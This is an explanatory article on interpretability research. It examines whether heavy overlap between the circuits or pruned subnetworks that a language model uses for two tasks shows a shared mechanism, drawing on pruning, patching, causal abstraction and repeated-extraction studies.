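# Does overlap between the subnetworks used for two tasks show that the tasks share a mechanism?

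## How subnetworks are found and how their overlap is measured

A large neural network uses the same set of trained parts for many tasks. One language model can add numbers, make verbs agree with their subjects and complete facts about capital cities, though nobody assigned its parts to these tasks. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have developed methods for finding the parts that matter for one task. A set of parts found this way is called a subnetwork. When the subnetworks for two tasks have many parts in common, researchers have often concluded that the network solves both tasks in the same way.

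### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a noun to the later position where the model has to produce a verb. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes the vector at each position separately, passing it through thousands of hidden units called neurons. After the last layer, a final step converts each vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

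Heads and blocks all take their input from one running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Researchers say that they "read from" and "write to" the stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Because every contribution goes into the same sum, the output of any head or block can affect any later one, not just those in the next layer.

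Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with the heads and blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every node downstream. A circuit is a subnetwork described as a set of nodes and edges in this graph that is causally responsible for some behaviour. The graphs are large. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that was the usual test model for circuit research when the paper appeared.

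Researchers can divide a network into components, each an attention head or a whole MLP block, or more finely into single neurons. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B has 1,188. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Two circuits that overlap heavily at one level may barely overlap at the other.

### Finding a subnetwork with a mask

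One family of methods finds a subnetwork by removing parts of the network. A mask assigns a one or a zero to each weight or component, and a zero switches that item off. Researchers look for a mask with many zeros that barely reduces the network's performance on the task, and the weights or components left on form the subnetwork. Some researchers train the mask by letting each entry vary between zero and one and adjusting the entries until they settle at zero or one, while others remove weights or components step by step.

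Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, used two methods to prune BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They first trained a separate copy of BERT further on each of their tasks, which came from GLUE, a benchmark of nine English sentence-understanding tasks. For magnitude pruning, they then deleted the 10% of weights closest to zero, checked the score, and repeated this for as long as the model kept more than 90% of its full performance.

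In structured pruning they removed whole heads and MLP blocks instead. Nobody can try every combination, since 144 heads alone allow 2¹⁴⁴ masks, so they estimated how much each head mattered. Imagine a dial ξ on the head's output, set to 1, where 0 would mean "off". The importance of the head is the average steepness with which the model's error L responds to a small turn of the dial:

importance = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ|

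Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others could get a score near zero. In each round, Prasanna and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring MLP block. When they could no longer prune both together within the 90% limit, they pruned heads alone, then MLP blocks alone.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what breaks. The crudest form sets the part's output to zero. Hanna and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that zero may lie outside the range of values the rest of the network normally receives, so the model can fail even if the part was unimportant. Many researchers therefore use the part's average activity over many inputs instead, or its activity on some other prompt.

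### Scoring parts by their causal effect

The second family of methods uses activity from another prompt, so it starts with a pair of prompts. To study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, researchers take a clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", which a competent model continues with "are", and a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". The prompts differ in one word, so every difference in the network's activity between the two runs comes from that word. A metric then turns the model's behaviour into one number. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which should be high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one.

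Activation patching tests one edge at a time. Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node. They then run it on the clean prompt and record the metric. Next, they rerun the clean prompt but replace the activity on a single edge, such as the one from a head in layer 3 to the MLP block in layer 7, with the activity stored from the corrupted run. If the metric falls from 2 to 0.5, that edge carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and they include it in the circuit. They leave the edge out if the metric stays at 2. Researchers choose how large the drop must be for an edge to be included.

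Patching can find only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. Suppose a component only raises the scores of verbs in general. Its output is the same on both prompts, so swapping one output for the other changes nothing, and patching leaves the component out of the agreement circuit even if the model would do badly without it. A pruning mask would probably keep it. Pruning and patching can therefore find different subnetworks even when both work as intended, so an overlap figure means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

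Patching is also slow, because it needs a fresh run for each of the 32,491 edges and for every pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Write z for what the edge carries on the clean prompt, z′ for what it carries on the corrupted one, and M for the metric. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

(z′ − z) × slope of M

where the slope measures how strongly M responds, on the clean prompt, to a small change in what the receiving node takes in. One backward pass, the same operation that networks use in training, yields the slopes for all edges at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore score the whole graph.

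The estimate is accurate where the metric changes linearly with the edge's value and poor where the metric levels off. Suppose an edge carries z = 2 on the clean prompt and z′ = 0 on the corrupted one, and M rises linearly from −2 at z = 0 to 2 at z = 1, then stays flat. Actually patching the edge lowers M from 2 to −2, a change of −4. But the slope at the clean value is zero, so the estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, and the method would discard an edge that the answer depends on.

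Hanna and colleagues repaired this with integrated gradients, and the result is known as EAP-IG. Instead of one slope at the clean prompt, they average the slopes at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. No word lies a fifth of the way from "key" to "keys", so they blend the vectors into which the model first turns the words. With m points the score is

(z′ − z) × (1/m) × (sum of the slopes at 1/m, 2/m, … , m/m of the way)

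Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5. In the invented case, if z grows evenly, the five points lie at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6, so the score is −2 × 1.6 = −3.2. This is still an approximation of −4, but the edge now ranks among the important ones. Real networks also have such flat spots. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, and Hanna and colleagues found no working circuit with that method until they allowed 1,000 edges.

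To turn scores into a circuit, researchers must decide how many edges or nodes to keep. Kisako and colleagues report results for the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set that by itself preserves 85% of the model's behaviour on the task (a faithfulness of 85%). Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already included, so every edge has a path to the output. Li and Subramani score nodes. In their main results, they take the top 10% of nodes for each of 1,000 examples and keep those that appear in at least half of the examples. These choices affect the size of the circuits, which affects every measure of overlap.

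### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union or IoU. It divides the number of parts that two subnetworks share by the number of parts found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This overlap measure is 1 for identical subnetworks and 0 for subnetworks with nothing in common. Researchers compute it over nodes or edges. Containment instead divides the number of shared nodes or edges by the size of the smaller subnetwork, which gives the fraction of the smaller subnetwork that lies inside the larger one.

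A small invented example has room for all of these. Let M0, M3 and M5 be MLP blocks and h1 to h4 attention heads, and let the circuits for tasks A and B be two chains:

- Task A: input → M0 → h1 → h2 → M3 → output
- Task B: input → M0 → h1 → h3 → M3 → h4 → M5 → output

Task A's circuit has 4 components and 5 edges, and task B's has 6 components and 7 edges. They share three components (M0, h1 and M3) but only two edges (from the input to M0 and from M0 to h1).

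| | Components | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 3 | 2 |
| Found in either | 7 | 10 |
| Jaccard index | 3/7 = 0.43 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Containment in the smaller circuit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The same pair of circuits overlaps by 0.20 or 0.75, depending on the measure. Part of the gap comes from M3, which is in both circuits but sends its output straight to the final step in task A and to another head in task B. This difference affects the overlap only if the measure counts edges rather than components.

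Containment and the Jaccard index differ more when the circuits are unequal in size. If a circuit of 10 components lies wholly inside a circuit of 100, containment is 1 and the Jaccard index is only 0.10. Containment can instead be misleadingly high, because a circuit that includes most of the network will contain almost any other. Hanna and colleagues found an example when they computed the shared fraction in both directions for each pair of circuits. Their circuit for hypernymy, where the model has to name the category a word belongs to, covered much of many other circuits simply because it was big.

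### From shared parts to a shared mechanism

The inference drawn from these numbers is that a network solves two tasks by the same mechanism if the subnetworks that matter for them have many parts in common.

As early as 2020, Prasanna and colleagues suggested in a study of BERT that the overlap between subnetworks might be a useful way to characterise the tasks themselves. For each pair of GLUE tasks, they counted the attention heads that survived structured pruning in both. Co-author Anna Rogers explained the reasoning in *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article for a wider readership in The Gradient. She wrote that subnetworks that stayed consistent across similar tasks would indicate consistent reasoning strategies.

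The more similar tasks did not share more heads. Two of the GLUE tasks, MRPC and QQP, ask whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. A third, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. On average, 89 of the 144 heads survived for MRPC, 78 for QQP and 95 for MNLI. The two paraphrase tasks shared 52 heads, QQP and MNLI shared 55, and MRPC and MNLI shared 64. The Jaccard indices calculated from these averages are about 0.45, 0.46 and 0.54, and containment puts the three pairs in the same order. The set of surviving heads varied considerably with the random seed, so the gap between 52 and 55 is too small to mean anything, but the paraphrase tasks did not stand out as a pair.

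Prasanna and colleagues found the overlaps somewhat larger than independent selection of heads would produce. They examined the attention patterns of the surviving heads and saw no sign that two tasks relied on the same linguistic patterns in individual heads. They offered two possible explanations for the overlap, shared heuristics and patterns spread over combinations of parts, and left the question to future work. By contrast, Li and Subramani name three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. Those studies compared circuits for language-model tasks, where the prompt alone sets the task and the network is not retrained between tasks, so a shared head has the same weights in both. In the GLUE comparison, each task had its own retrained copy of BERT, so a shared head had the same position and origin but not the same weights.

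The inference is appealing because a language model has far more behaviours than anyone could reverse-engineer one by one. If a fairly small number of mechanisms served most of them, an explanation worked out for one task would also apply to others. Li and Subramani take this possibility seriously, though they criticise how others have interpreted overlap. They suggest that training may favour reusable routines, and that these routines may be part of the reason models cope with new situations.

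Engineers have a more practical interest in shared subnetworks, because they want to know what will transfer from one task to another. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* reports finding subnetworks of BERT that could learn a task as well as the full model, even with 40% to 90% of the weights removed. The subnetworks found with BERT's original training task, guessing hidden words, transferred to all the other tasks tested, while those found on any other task transferred poorly or not at all. *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) reports gains from selectively sharing pruned subnetworks between tasks when one model learns several together. If overlap revealed a common mechanism, engineers could use it to choose in advance which tasks to train together.

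Some methods change a model's knowledge of a particular fact by rewriting specific weight matrices. Li and Subramani point out that such an edit may disturb other behaviours if the same matrices support many tasks. To change one behaviour without affecting the rest, an editor needs to know whether a component that appears in two circuits serves the same function in both.

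## What it means for two tasks to share a mechanism

Researchers may say that two tasks share a mechanism because both depend on the same parts of the model, because those parts do the same work in both, or because it solves both by the same steps. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Philosophers of science give "mechanism" a fairly definite meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the word came in the late twentieth century to stand for an explanation of what a whole can do in terms of the organisation and activities of its components. Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) builds on the account in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, by Machamer, Darden and Craver. In that account, working parts, such as neurons or filters, carry out activities, such as firing or filtering, and their organisation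 in space and time produces the behaviour of the whole. Craver adds that every mechanism is a mechanism of something. A cell, for example, has mechanisms only for the particular things it does, and a part belongs to one of these mechanisms if it helps to explain that activity.

A transformer has a mechanism for verb agreement and a mechanism for addition. Comparing the two requires comparing their parts, what the parts do, and how the parts are organised. A Jaccard index compares the parts and, if it counts edges, some of their organisation, but not what the parts do.

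### Five claims under one name

"The tasks share a mechanism" can mean any of the following:

- Shared parts: the same heads, MLP blocks or neurons matter for both tasks.
- Shared roles: those parts also respond to the same information in both tasks and feed the same later steps.
- A shared algorithm: the network runs the same steps for both tasks, on the same internal variables, in the same place.
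- A duplicated algorithm: the network runs the same steps for both tasks, but on separate parts.
- A shared subroutine: the tasks have one stretch of computation in common and differ before or after it.

If two tasks share an algorithm, they also share parts, and those parts play the same roles in both. But tasks can share parts without sharing an algorithm, since the same parts may do different work in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied a class of attention heads that it calls lexical task heads. It reports that, on average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task in an instruction or showed it through examples. Similar tasks, such as retrieving different kinds of facts, also had many of these heads in common. However, the paper warns that a head used in several tasks need not function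 the same way in each, and may often produce different outputs.

Two circuits can share a subroutine and still have a low Jaccard index. Suppose each circuit has 40 components, and 10 of them form a subroutine that both circuits run. The index is 10/70, or 0.14, even though the subroutine makes up a quarter of each circuit.

It can also be hard to tell a shared subroutine from an overlap of parts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of a single task. One of its tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The variants include a version with three people and versions with different syntax. For some pairs of variants, the circuit found on one also worked on the other, but the second variant's circuit did not work on the first.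 According to the paper, this could mean either that one mechanism contains the other or that the two are distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. One-way transfer appeared for IOI in all three models tested. It also appeared in one model for entity binding, where the model has to track which attribute belongs to which object. It did not appear among the variants of arithmetic or sequence completion.

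These results also give reason to doubt that each task has a single mechanism. Researchers define a task by a set of prompts, and a network may handle some of those prompts differently from others. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* mixed the prompts of two tasks, existing methods returned one circuit that combined distinct mechanisms. If two circuits each combine several mechanisms, the overlap between them might come from only some of the prompts for each task.

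### Related tasks

All five claims are about how one particular network computes its answers. Calling two tasks related is a looser claim. It may mean that they deal with similar content, that models good at one tend to be good at the other, or that training on one helps with the other. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, an online post, lists a dozen ways to measure the distance between tasks. One is to train a simple classifier to tell true English sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity, then test it on Spanish sentences. Another is to train the model on task A and measure how much it improves at task B. A third is to ablate each part of the model in turn and compare the damage to the two tasks.

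These measures can conflict with each other, and they can be wrong about whether two tasks share a mechanism. Naming the capital of France and counting the letters in "Paris" concern the same city, but the first requires a stored fact and the second requires spelling. If larger models do better at nearly everything, scores on translation and on chess puzzles will rise together across models, whether or not the two tasks share a mechanism. Training on one quiz may help with another only because it teaches the model the answer format. Conversely, completing a name in a story and completing a variable in a program have hardly any content in common, but a model could do both with a routine that copies an earlier word.

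The post also proposes artificial tasks whose relations are known in advance. Each task is a chain of small logical functions, with a choice between two functions at every step, so a binary code identifies the task. Tasks 011 and 010, for example, have the same first two steps and differ in the third. Researchers could train a network on many such tasks and see which measures recover the relations. However, the structure of the tasks does not show whether a network learns the common steps once and uses them for both tasks, or learns them twice.

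### Causal abstraction as a definition of sameness

Stating exactly when two computations follow the same algorithm requires a single language for networks and algorithms. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the activities of its neurons. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that causal models can also represent any program or algorithm.

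*Causal Abstraction* uses a task with two pairs of shapes as one example. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair matches and Y₂ for whether the second does, then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to solve this task and aligned it with the algorithm. An alignment assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable and sets aside the neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for Y₁ and the other four for Y₂. The alignment also translates each group's activity into a value of its variable, here True or False.

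The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm,

τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. In words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates, or translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm.

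In the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. If Y₁ is forced to False, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer becomes True. If the first four neurons represent Y₁, then giving them the activity they have on an input with an unmatched first pair must also change the network's answer to True. Researchers also run this test, called an interchange intervention, on trained models. A network that reached correct answers in another way could fail it.

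The definition relates one network to one algorithm, but it can be extended to two tasks. The tasks have a shared algorithm if the same algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network on both, under the same alignment. If the algorithm fits both tasks but each needs a different group of neurons, the algorithm is duplicated. A shared subroutine requires only that some variables, the rules that connect them and their alignment be the same in both tasks. For example, a second task might be to decide whether both pairs match. It also needs Y₁ and Y₂, but its last step checks that both are True. A single part has the same role in both tasks if it belongs to the same variable, under the same translation, and that variable feeds the same later variables. Shared parts are the weakest condition, requiring only that some neurons appear in both alignments, whatever variables they stand for.

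Whether two tasks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They first drop the variables for the individual comparisons and swaps, which leaves one partly sorted list for each pass. They then merge the passes, which leaves only the unsorted list and the sorted one. The resulting model fits every correct sorting method, so all sorting programs share an algorithm at that level, even though bubble sort differs from most of them at the level of individual comparisons.

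Philosophers face the same difficulty when they classify mechanisms in general. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type always depends partly on convention. A blog essay, *In Response to Craver* (2016), summarises the reasoning. A very abstract description hides real differences between mechanisms, while a very detailed one makes every mechanism a kind of its own. No level in between is objectively correct, so scientists choose one to suit their purpose. Someone editing a network's weights needs a description that includes where the network stores information, whereas someone predicting which errors a model will make on both tasks may need only the steps of the computation.

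Claims of sameness can still be tested. Once researchers have chosen an algorithm and an alignment, they can intervene on the network and check whether it behaves as predicted. Trained networks rarely fit perfectly, so in practice researchers look for approximate abstraction, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains. Geiger and colleagues describe one score for this fit, the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A claim that two tasks share an algorithm is therefore complete only if it specifies the algorithm, an alignment for each task and a minimum score.

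### Complete overlap, separate computations

A network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units shows how far shared parts can be from a shared algorithm. The hidden units compute

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

Task A is to output a, and task B is to output b. The network solves them with

A = (h₁ + h₂)/2 = a and B = (h₁ − h₂)/2 = b

Both tasks need both hidden units, so the Jaccard index over hidden units is 1. With a = 6 and b = 2, the units have the values 8 and 4, and ablating either one spoils both answers:

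| | Task A (correct: 6) | Task B (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Network intact | 6 | 2 |
| h₁ set to 0 | 2 | −2 |
| h₂ set to 0 | 4 | 4 |

Activation patching gives the same result. If the corrupted input has a equal to 1 and b still equal to 2, patching either hidden unit changes task A's output from 6 to 3.5. A similar change to b shows that both units also affect task B. Cross-task faithfulness, which Kisako and colleagues use to measure functional rather than structural overlap, is also perfect at the level of hidden units, because keeping task A's units intact preserves everything task B needs.

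Yet the two outputs depend on unrelated inputs. If b rises from 2 to 10, h₁ rises to 16 and h₂ falls to −4, but task A's output stays at 6 because the two changes cancel.

A change of basis removes the overlap. Describe the hidden layer by two new quantities instead of h₁ and h₂:

u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/2

The new description keeps all the information, since h₁ = u + v and h₂ = u − v. But task A now uses only u and task B uses only v, so the Jaccard index falls from 1 to 0. Setting u to 0 changes task A's output from 6 to 0 and leaves task B's at 2. Setting v to 0 changes task B's output from 2 to 0 and leaves task A's at 6.

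Geiger and colleagues call such a one-to-one redescription a bijective translation. In one of their examples, a network stores two binary inputs in two hidden variables whose axes are rotated by 20 degrees, so each variable mixes both inputs. Rotating the axes back separates the inputs. In their account, neurons, directions in activation space and whole attention heads can all qualify as separable components, and experiments have to show which division is useful for a given network.

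When outputs are simple weighted sums, as they are here, some change of basis will separate any two of them unless one is a multiple of the other. Finding such a basis therefore proves little by itself. In this network, however, the new quantities also depend on separate inputs, u only on a and v only on b. If task B instead output a + b, a change of basis could still separate the two tasks in the hidden layer, but both would depend on a.

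Looking at one unit at a time would not reveal the difference either. In both tasks, h₁ responds to a + b and the network adds half of h₁ to the output. But h₂ cancels the contribution of b in task A and the contribution of a in task B, so a different part of h₁ remains in the output. Finding out what h₁ contributes to a task therefore requires looking at what the rest of the network does with it.

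The two tasks do share parts of the network, and deleting h₁ will break both. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network computes a and b in the same way.

### No overlap, the same algorithm

A network could add two-digit numbers for two tasks, totalling prices and totalling distances. For prices, it uses three units. The first adds the last digits, the second records whether there is a carry, and the third adds the first digits and the carry. For 27 + 15, the units hold 12, 1 and 4, and the answer is the 4 followed by the last digit of 12, which makes 42. For distances, the network uses an exact copy of this adder on three other units.

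The Jaccard index is 0. When the carry unit of the price adder is set to 0, the network answers 32 instead of 42 for prices but still adds distances correctly. Cross-task faithfulness also fails, because keeping the price adder intact does not restore correct distance sums when the distance adder receives corrupted values. The usual measures all indicate separate mechanisms, although the network follows the same steps in both tasks. Under causal abstraction, this is a duplicated algorithm, because one model with variables for the sum of the last digits, the carry and the sum of the first digits fits both tasks, with a different alignment for each.

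Craver uses the kidneys to make a similar point. A surgeon can disrupt one kidney without affecting the other, but the two are still filtering mechanisms of the same kind. In his view, showing that two mechanisms can be damaged separately is not enough to classify them as different kinds. They must also differ in the circumstances in which they work or in how they came about.

Researchers comparing different models can't use location as a criterion, because two models have no parts in common. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models can correspond: their function, when they appear in training, their position in the layers, their internal structure and connections, and their weights. He tried the scheme on a very simple component, the attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token. In four sizes of the Pythia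 language model, with nine random starting points for each, such heads emerged at similar points in training. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect it to match across models. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to, so they are good candidates for a common function, but he did not prove that they share one. The same criteria can apply within a single model, and the two adders would count as the same by most of them.

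### The inference in three premises

With these distinctions in place, the inference from overlap looks like this:

- P1: The extracted parts are the parts that each task uses.
- P2: The overlap is larger than the overlap between unrelated tasks.
- P3: The shared parts play the same role in both tasks.
- Conclusion: The tasks share a mechanism.

A Jaccard index alone establishes none of the premises.

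P1 concerns the extraction method. The blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes a test that Craver proposed in 2007 for whether a part belongs to a mechanism: changing the part should change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour should change the part. Ablation tests only whether changing the part changes the behaviour. Activation patching comes closer to testing both conditions, because it can pick out only parts whose activity changes when the prompt and the correct answer change. The post also reports Baumgartner and Casini's objection that the test requires intervening on the part and the whole independently, which is impossible because the part belongs to the whole. Interpretability researchers can largely avoid this problem by changing the prompt, which is not part of the network.

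P2 excludes general-purpose components. Suppose an early MLP block combines fragments of words into whole words on every prompt. It has the same role in addition and verb agreement, so P1 and P3 hold for it, and the two tasks do share that step. But every other pair of tasks shares it too, so we learn nothing specific about these two from the overlap. This matters in practice because Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks share most of their components whether or not the tasks are related.

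P3 matters most. In the two-unit network, the extraction is correct and the overlap is as large as possible, but the hidden units contribute different information to the two answers. No overlap measure can detect this difference, because such measures only record whether a part is present, not what it does.

Even if all three premises are true, they show that the tasks share a mechanism only in some senses. The premises establish shared parts and shared roles. They also establish a shared subroutine if the shared parts are connected to each other in the same way in both tasks. To establish a shared algorithm, researchers would also have to show that the remaining parts correspond. If the network implements the same algorithm in separate parts for each task, the subnetworks don't overlap, so this argument can't be used to detect the duplication.

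Craver examines the opposite inference, in which neuroscientists conclude that two abilities are of different kinds because they depend on separate mechanisms. As he states the rule behind this inference, two kinds of phenomena can still have a single underlying mechanism, as the two-unit network has one set of units for two tasks. The rule also leaves open whether scientists must merge two phenomena once they discover a common basis, as perhaps with rusting, burning and breathing. He calls these questions important and underdiscussed.

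### How much an overlap should change one's mind

Without proof of P3, an overlap can still count as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let S be the hypothesis that two tasks share a mechanism and O the observation that their subnetworks overlap heavily. Then

P(S | O) = P(O | S) P(S) / [P(O | S) P(S) + P(O | not S) P(not S)]

Suppose a researcher starts with P(S) = 0.5, where S is the claim that the two tasks share a mechanism, and expects a heavy overlap in 90% of cases where S is true. The probability of S after observing a heavy overlap depends on how often tasks without a shared mechanism overlap just as heavily. If they do so 80% of the time, the probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53. If they do so 20% of the time, it rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

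| Heavy overlap without a shared mechanism | Probability of S after heavy overlap | Probability of S after little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

If 80% of task pairs without a shared mechanism also overlap heavily, better detection of shared mechanisms would hardly help. Starting from even odds, the probability that two tasks share a mechanism would reach only 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.56, even if every shared mechanism produced a heavy overlap. Repeated observations would not help much either. With a detection rate of 90%, each independent observation of heavy overlap multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so five would bring the probability to 0.64. Observations from five language models are not independent if all five models have general-purpose components that appear in every circuit.

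The probability that two tasks share a mechanism before we measure their overlap also matters. If only one pair of tasks in ten shares a mechanism, heavy overlap raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.33 when 20% of pairs without a shared mechanism also overlap heavily, and to only 0.11 when 80% of them do.

The 90% figure, the chance of heavy overlap if S is true, depends on what S claims. It may be reasonable if S means that the tasks share one algorithm, which has to run on the same parts of the network. If S also covers duplicated algorithms, many shared mechanisms would leave no overlap. Suppose the figure falls to 50%, and the chance of heavy overlap when S is false is 20%. The probability of S is then 0.71 instead of 0.82 after heavy overlap, and 0.38 instead of 0.11 after little overlap. Little overlap is thus fairly strong evidence against a shared algorithm, but weak evidence against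 the broader claim that the network follows the same steps for both tasks, possibly in different places.

The overlap rate for tasks without a shared mechanism is the hardest figure to obtain, because researchers would first have to know which tasks those are. They usually use unrelated tasks instead, which may give too low a rate. Two multiple-choice quizzes both require the model to read a list of options and produce a letter, so their circuits may overlap heavily even if the model works out the answers in different ways. That overlap would look more significant than it is if researchers compared it with the overlap between a quiz and an addition task. A better comparison would be the overlap between one of the quizzes and a third multiple-choice task that needs a different kind of reasoning.

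## Whether the extracted parts are the parts the task uses

Researchers can test the first premise by extracting the subnetwork for a single task twice. If the two subnetworks differ, at least one of them includes parts the task can do without or lacks parts the task uses. The difference also limits how much overlap researchers can expect between two tasks, even if the network solves both in the same way.

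### Repeated extractions

Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT for each GLUE task with five random seeds. The seed set the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT, while the rest of the network always started from the same pretrained weights. They measured how well the sets of surviving heads agreed across seeds using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32 for every task.

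A rough calculation puts this on the same scale as the overlap between tasks. If a fraction p of the heads survives each run and kappa is κ, two runs should share a fraction

p² + κ × p(1 − p)

of all heads. For the paraphrase task MRPC, p is 89/144, or 0.62. Two MRPC runs should then share between 60 and 66 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.51 to 0.59, which is no better than the 0.54 between MRPC and the entailment task MNLI. By this estimate, switching from paraphrase to entailment changed the set of heads about as much as switching seeds did.

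At any stage of pruning, most heads had low importance scores, so Prasanna and colleagues could have removed any of them with about equal success, and small chance differences decided which ones they removed. For most tasks, the heads and MLP blocks that survived all five runs held only 10% to 26% of the model's weights, and a model reduced to them performed about 10 points worse on average. BERT thus had a stable core for most tasks, along with other parts that could replace one another.

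Each seed also produced its own retrained network, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between networks. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, avoided this problem by repeating the extraction on one trained network. They trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to pick the odd one out of four images. The other three images satisfied a rule with two parts, one about whether a shape was inside another ("Inside") and one about the number of shapes ("Number"). The researchers then froze the network's weights and trained three masks over them for each part of the rule.

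| Masks compared | Jaccard index, lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|
| Three masks for Inside | 0.96–0.99 |
| Three masks for Number | 0.13–0.52 |
| Inside against Number | 0.03–0.32 |

In every layer, the overlap between Inside and Number was lower than the overlap within either, which Lepori and colleagues took as a sign that the network handles the two in separate modules. How convincing this is depends on which within-group overlap is the benchmark. In the last layer, the overlap between the two was 0.32, about a third of the 0.99 for repeated Inside masks but more than three-quarters of the 0.41 for repeated Number masks. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the comparison between Inside and Number used only the weights that all three masks for each had in common. They also come from a single network.

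Even when a mask is perfectly repeatable, training may have built a solution from weights that the network does not use for the task. When Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights, they still found subnetworks that did better on one part of a rule than on the other, but ablating these subnetworks did not selectively harm that part. A mask therefore needs an ablation test as well as a check that it is repeatable.

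### Changing the inputs but not the task

Researchers have since repeated extractions on language models without retraining them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and must continue with the target. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so the researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and extracted circuits for each band, as well as for a fifth condition that mixed the bands. With three fresh samples of prompts per condition and five sizes of the Pythia language model, they obtained 75 circuits.

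The extraction method, ACDC, starts from the full graph, patches the edges one at a time, and permanently deletes an edge if patching it changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
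| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The last column comes from a transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions had in common, added the edges unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose. In the largest model, it rose by 0.76 on the band that supplied the edges and by 0.73 on the others. Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. When they repeated the extraction on the same band, about nine in ten of these edges did not reappear.

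Word frequency had a statistically reliable effect on the circuits, but it lowered their overlap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Most of the disagreement was already present between two extractions for the same frequency band. In the largest model, two circuits extracted for the same task and frequency band had a Jaccard index below 0.4.

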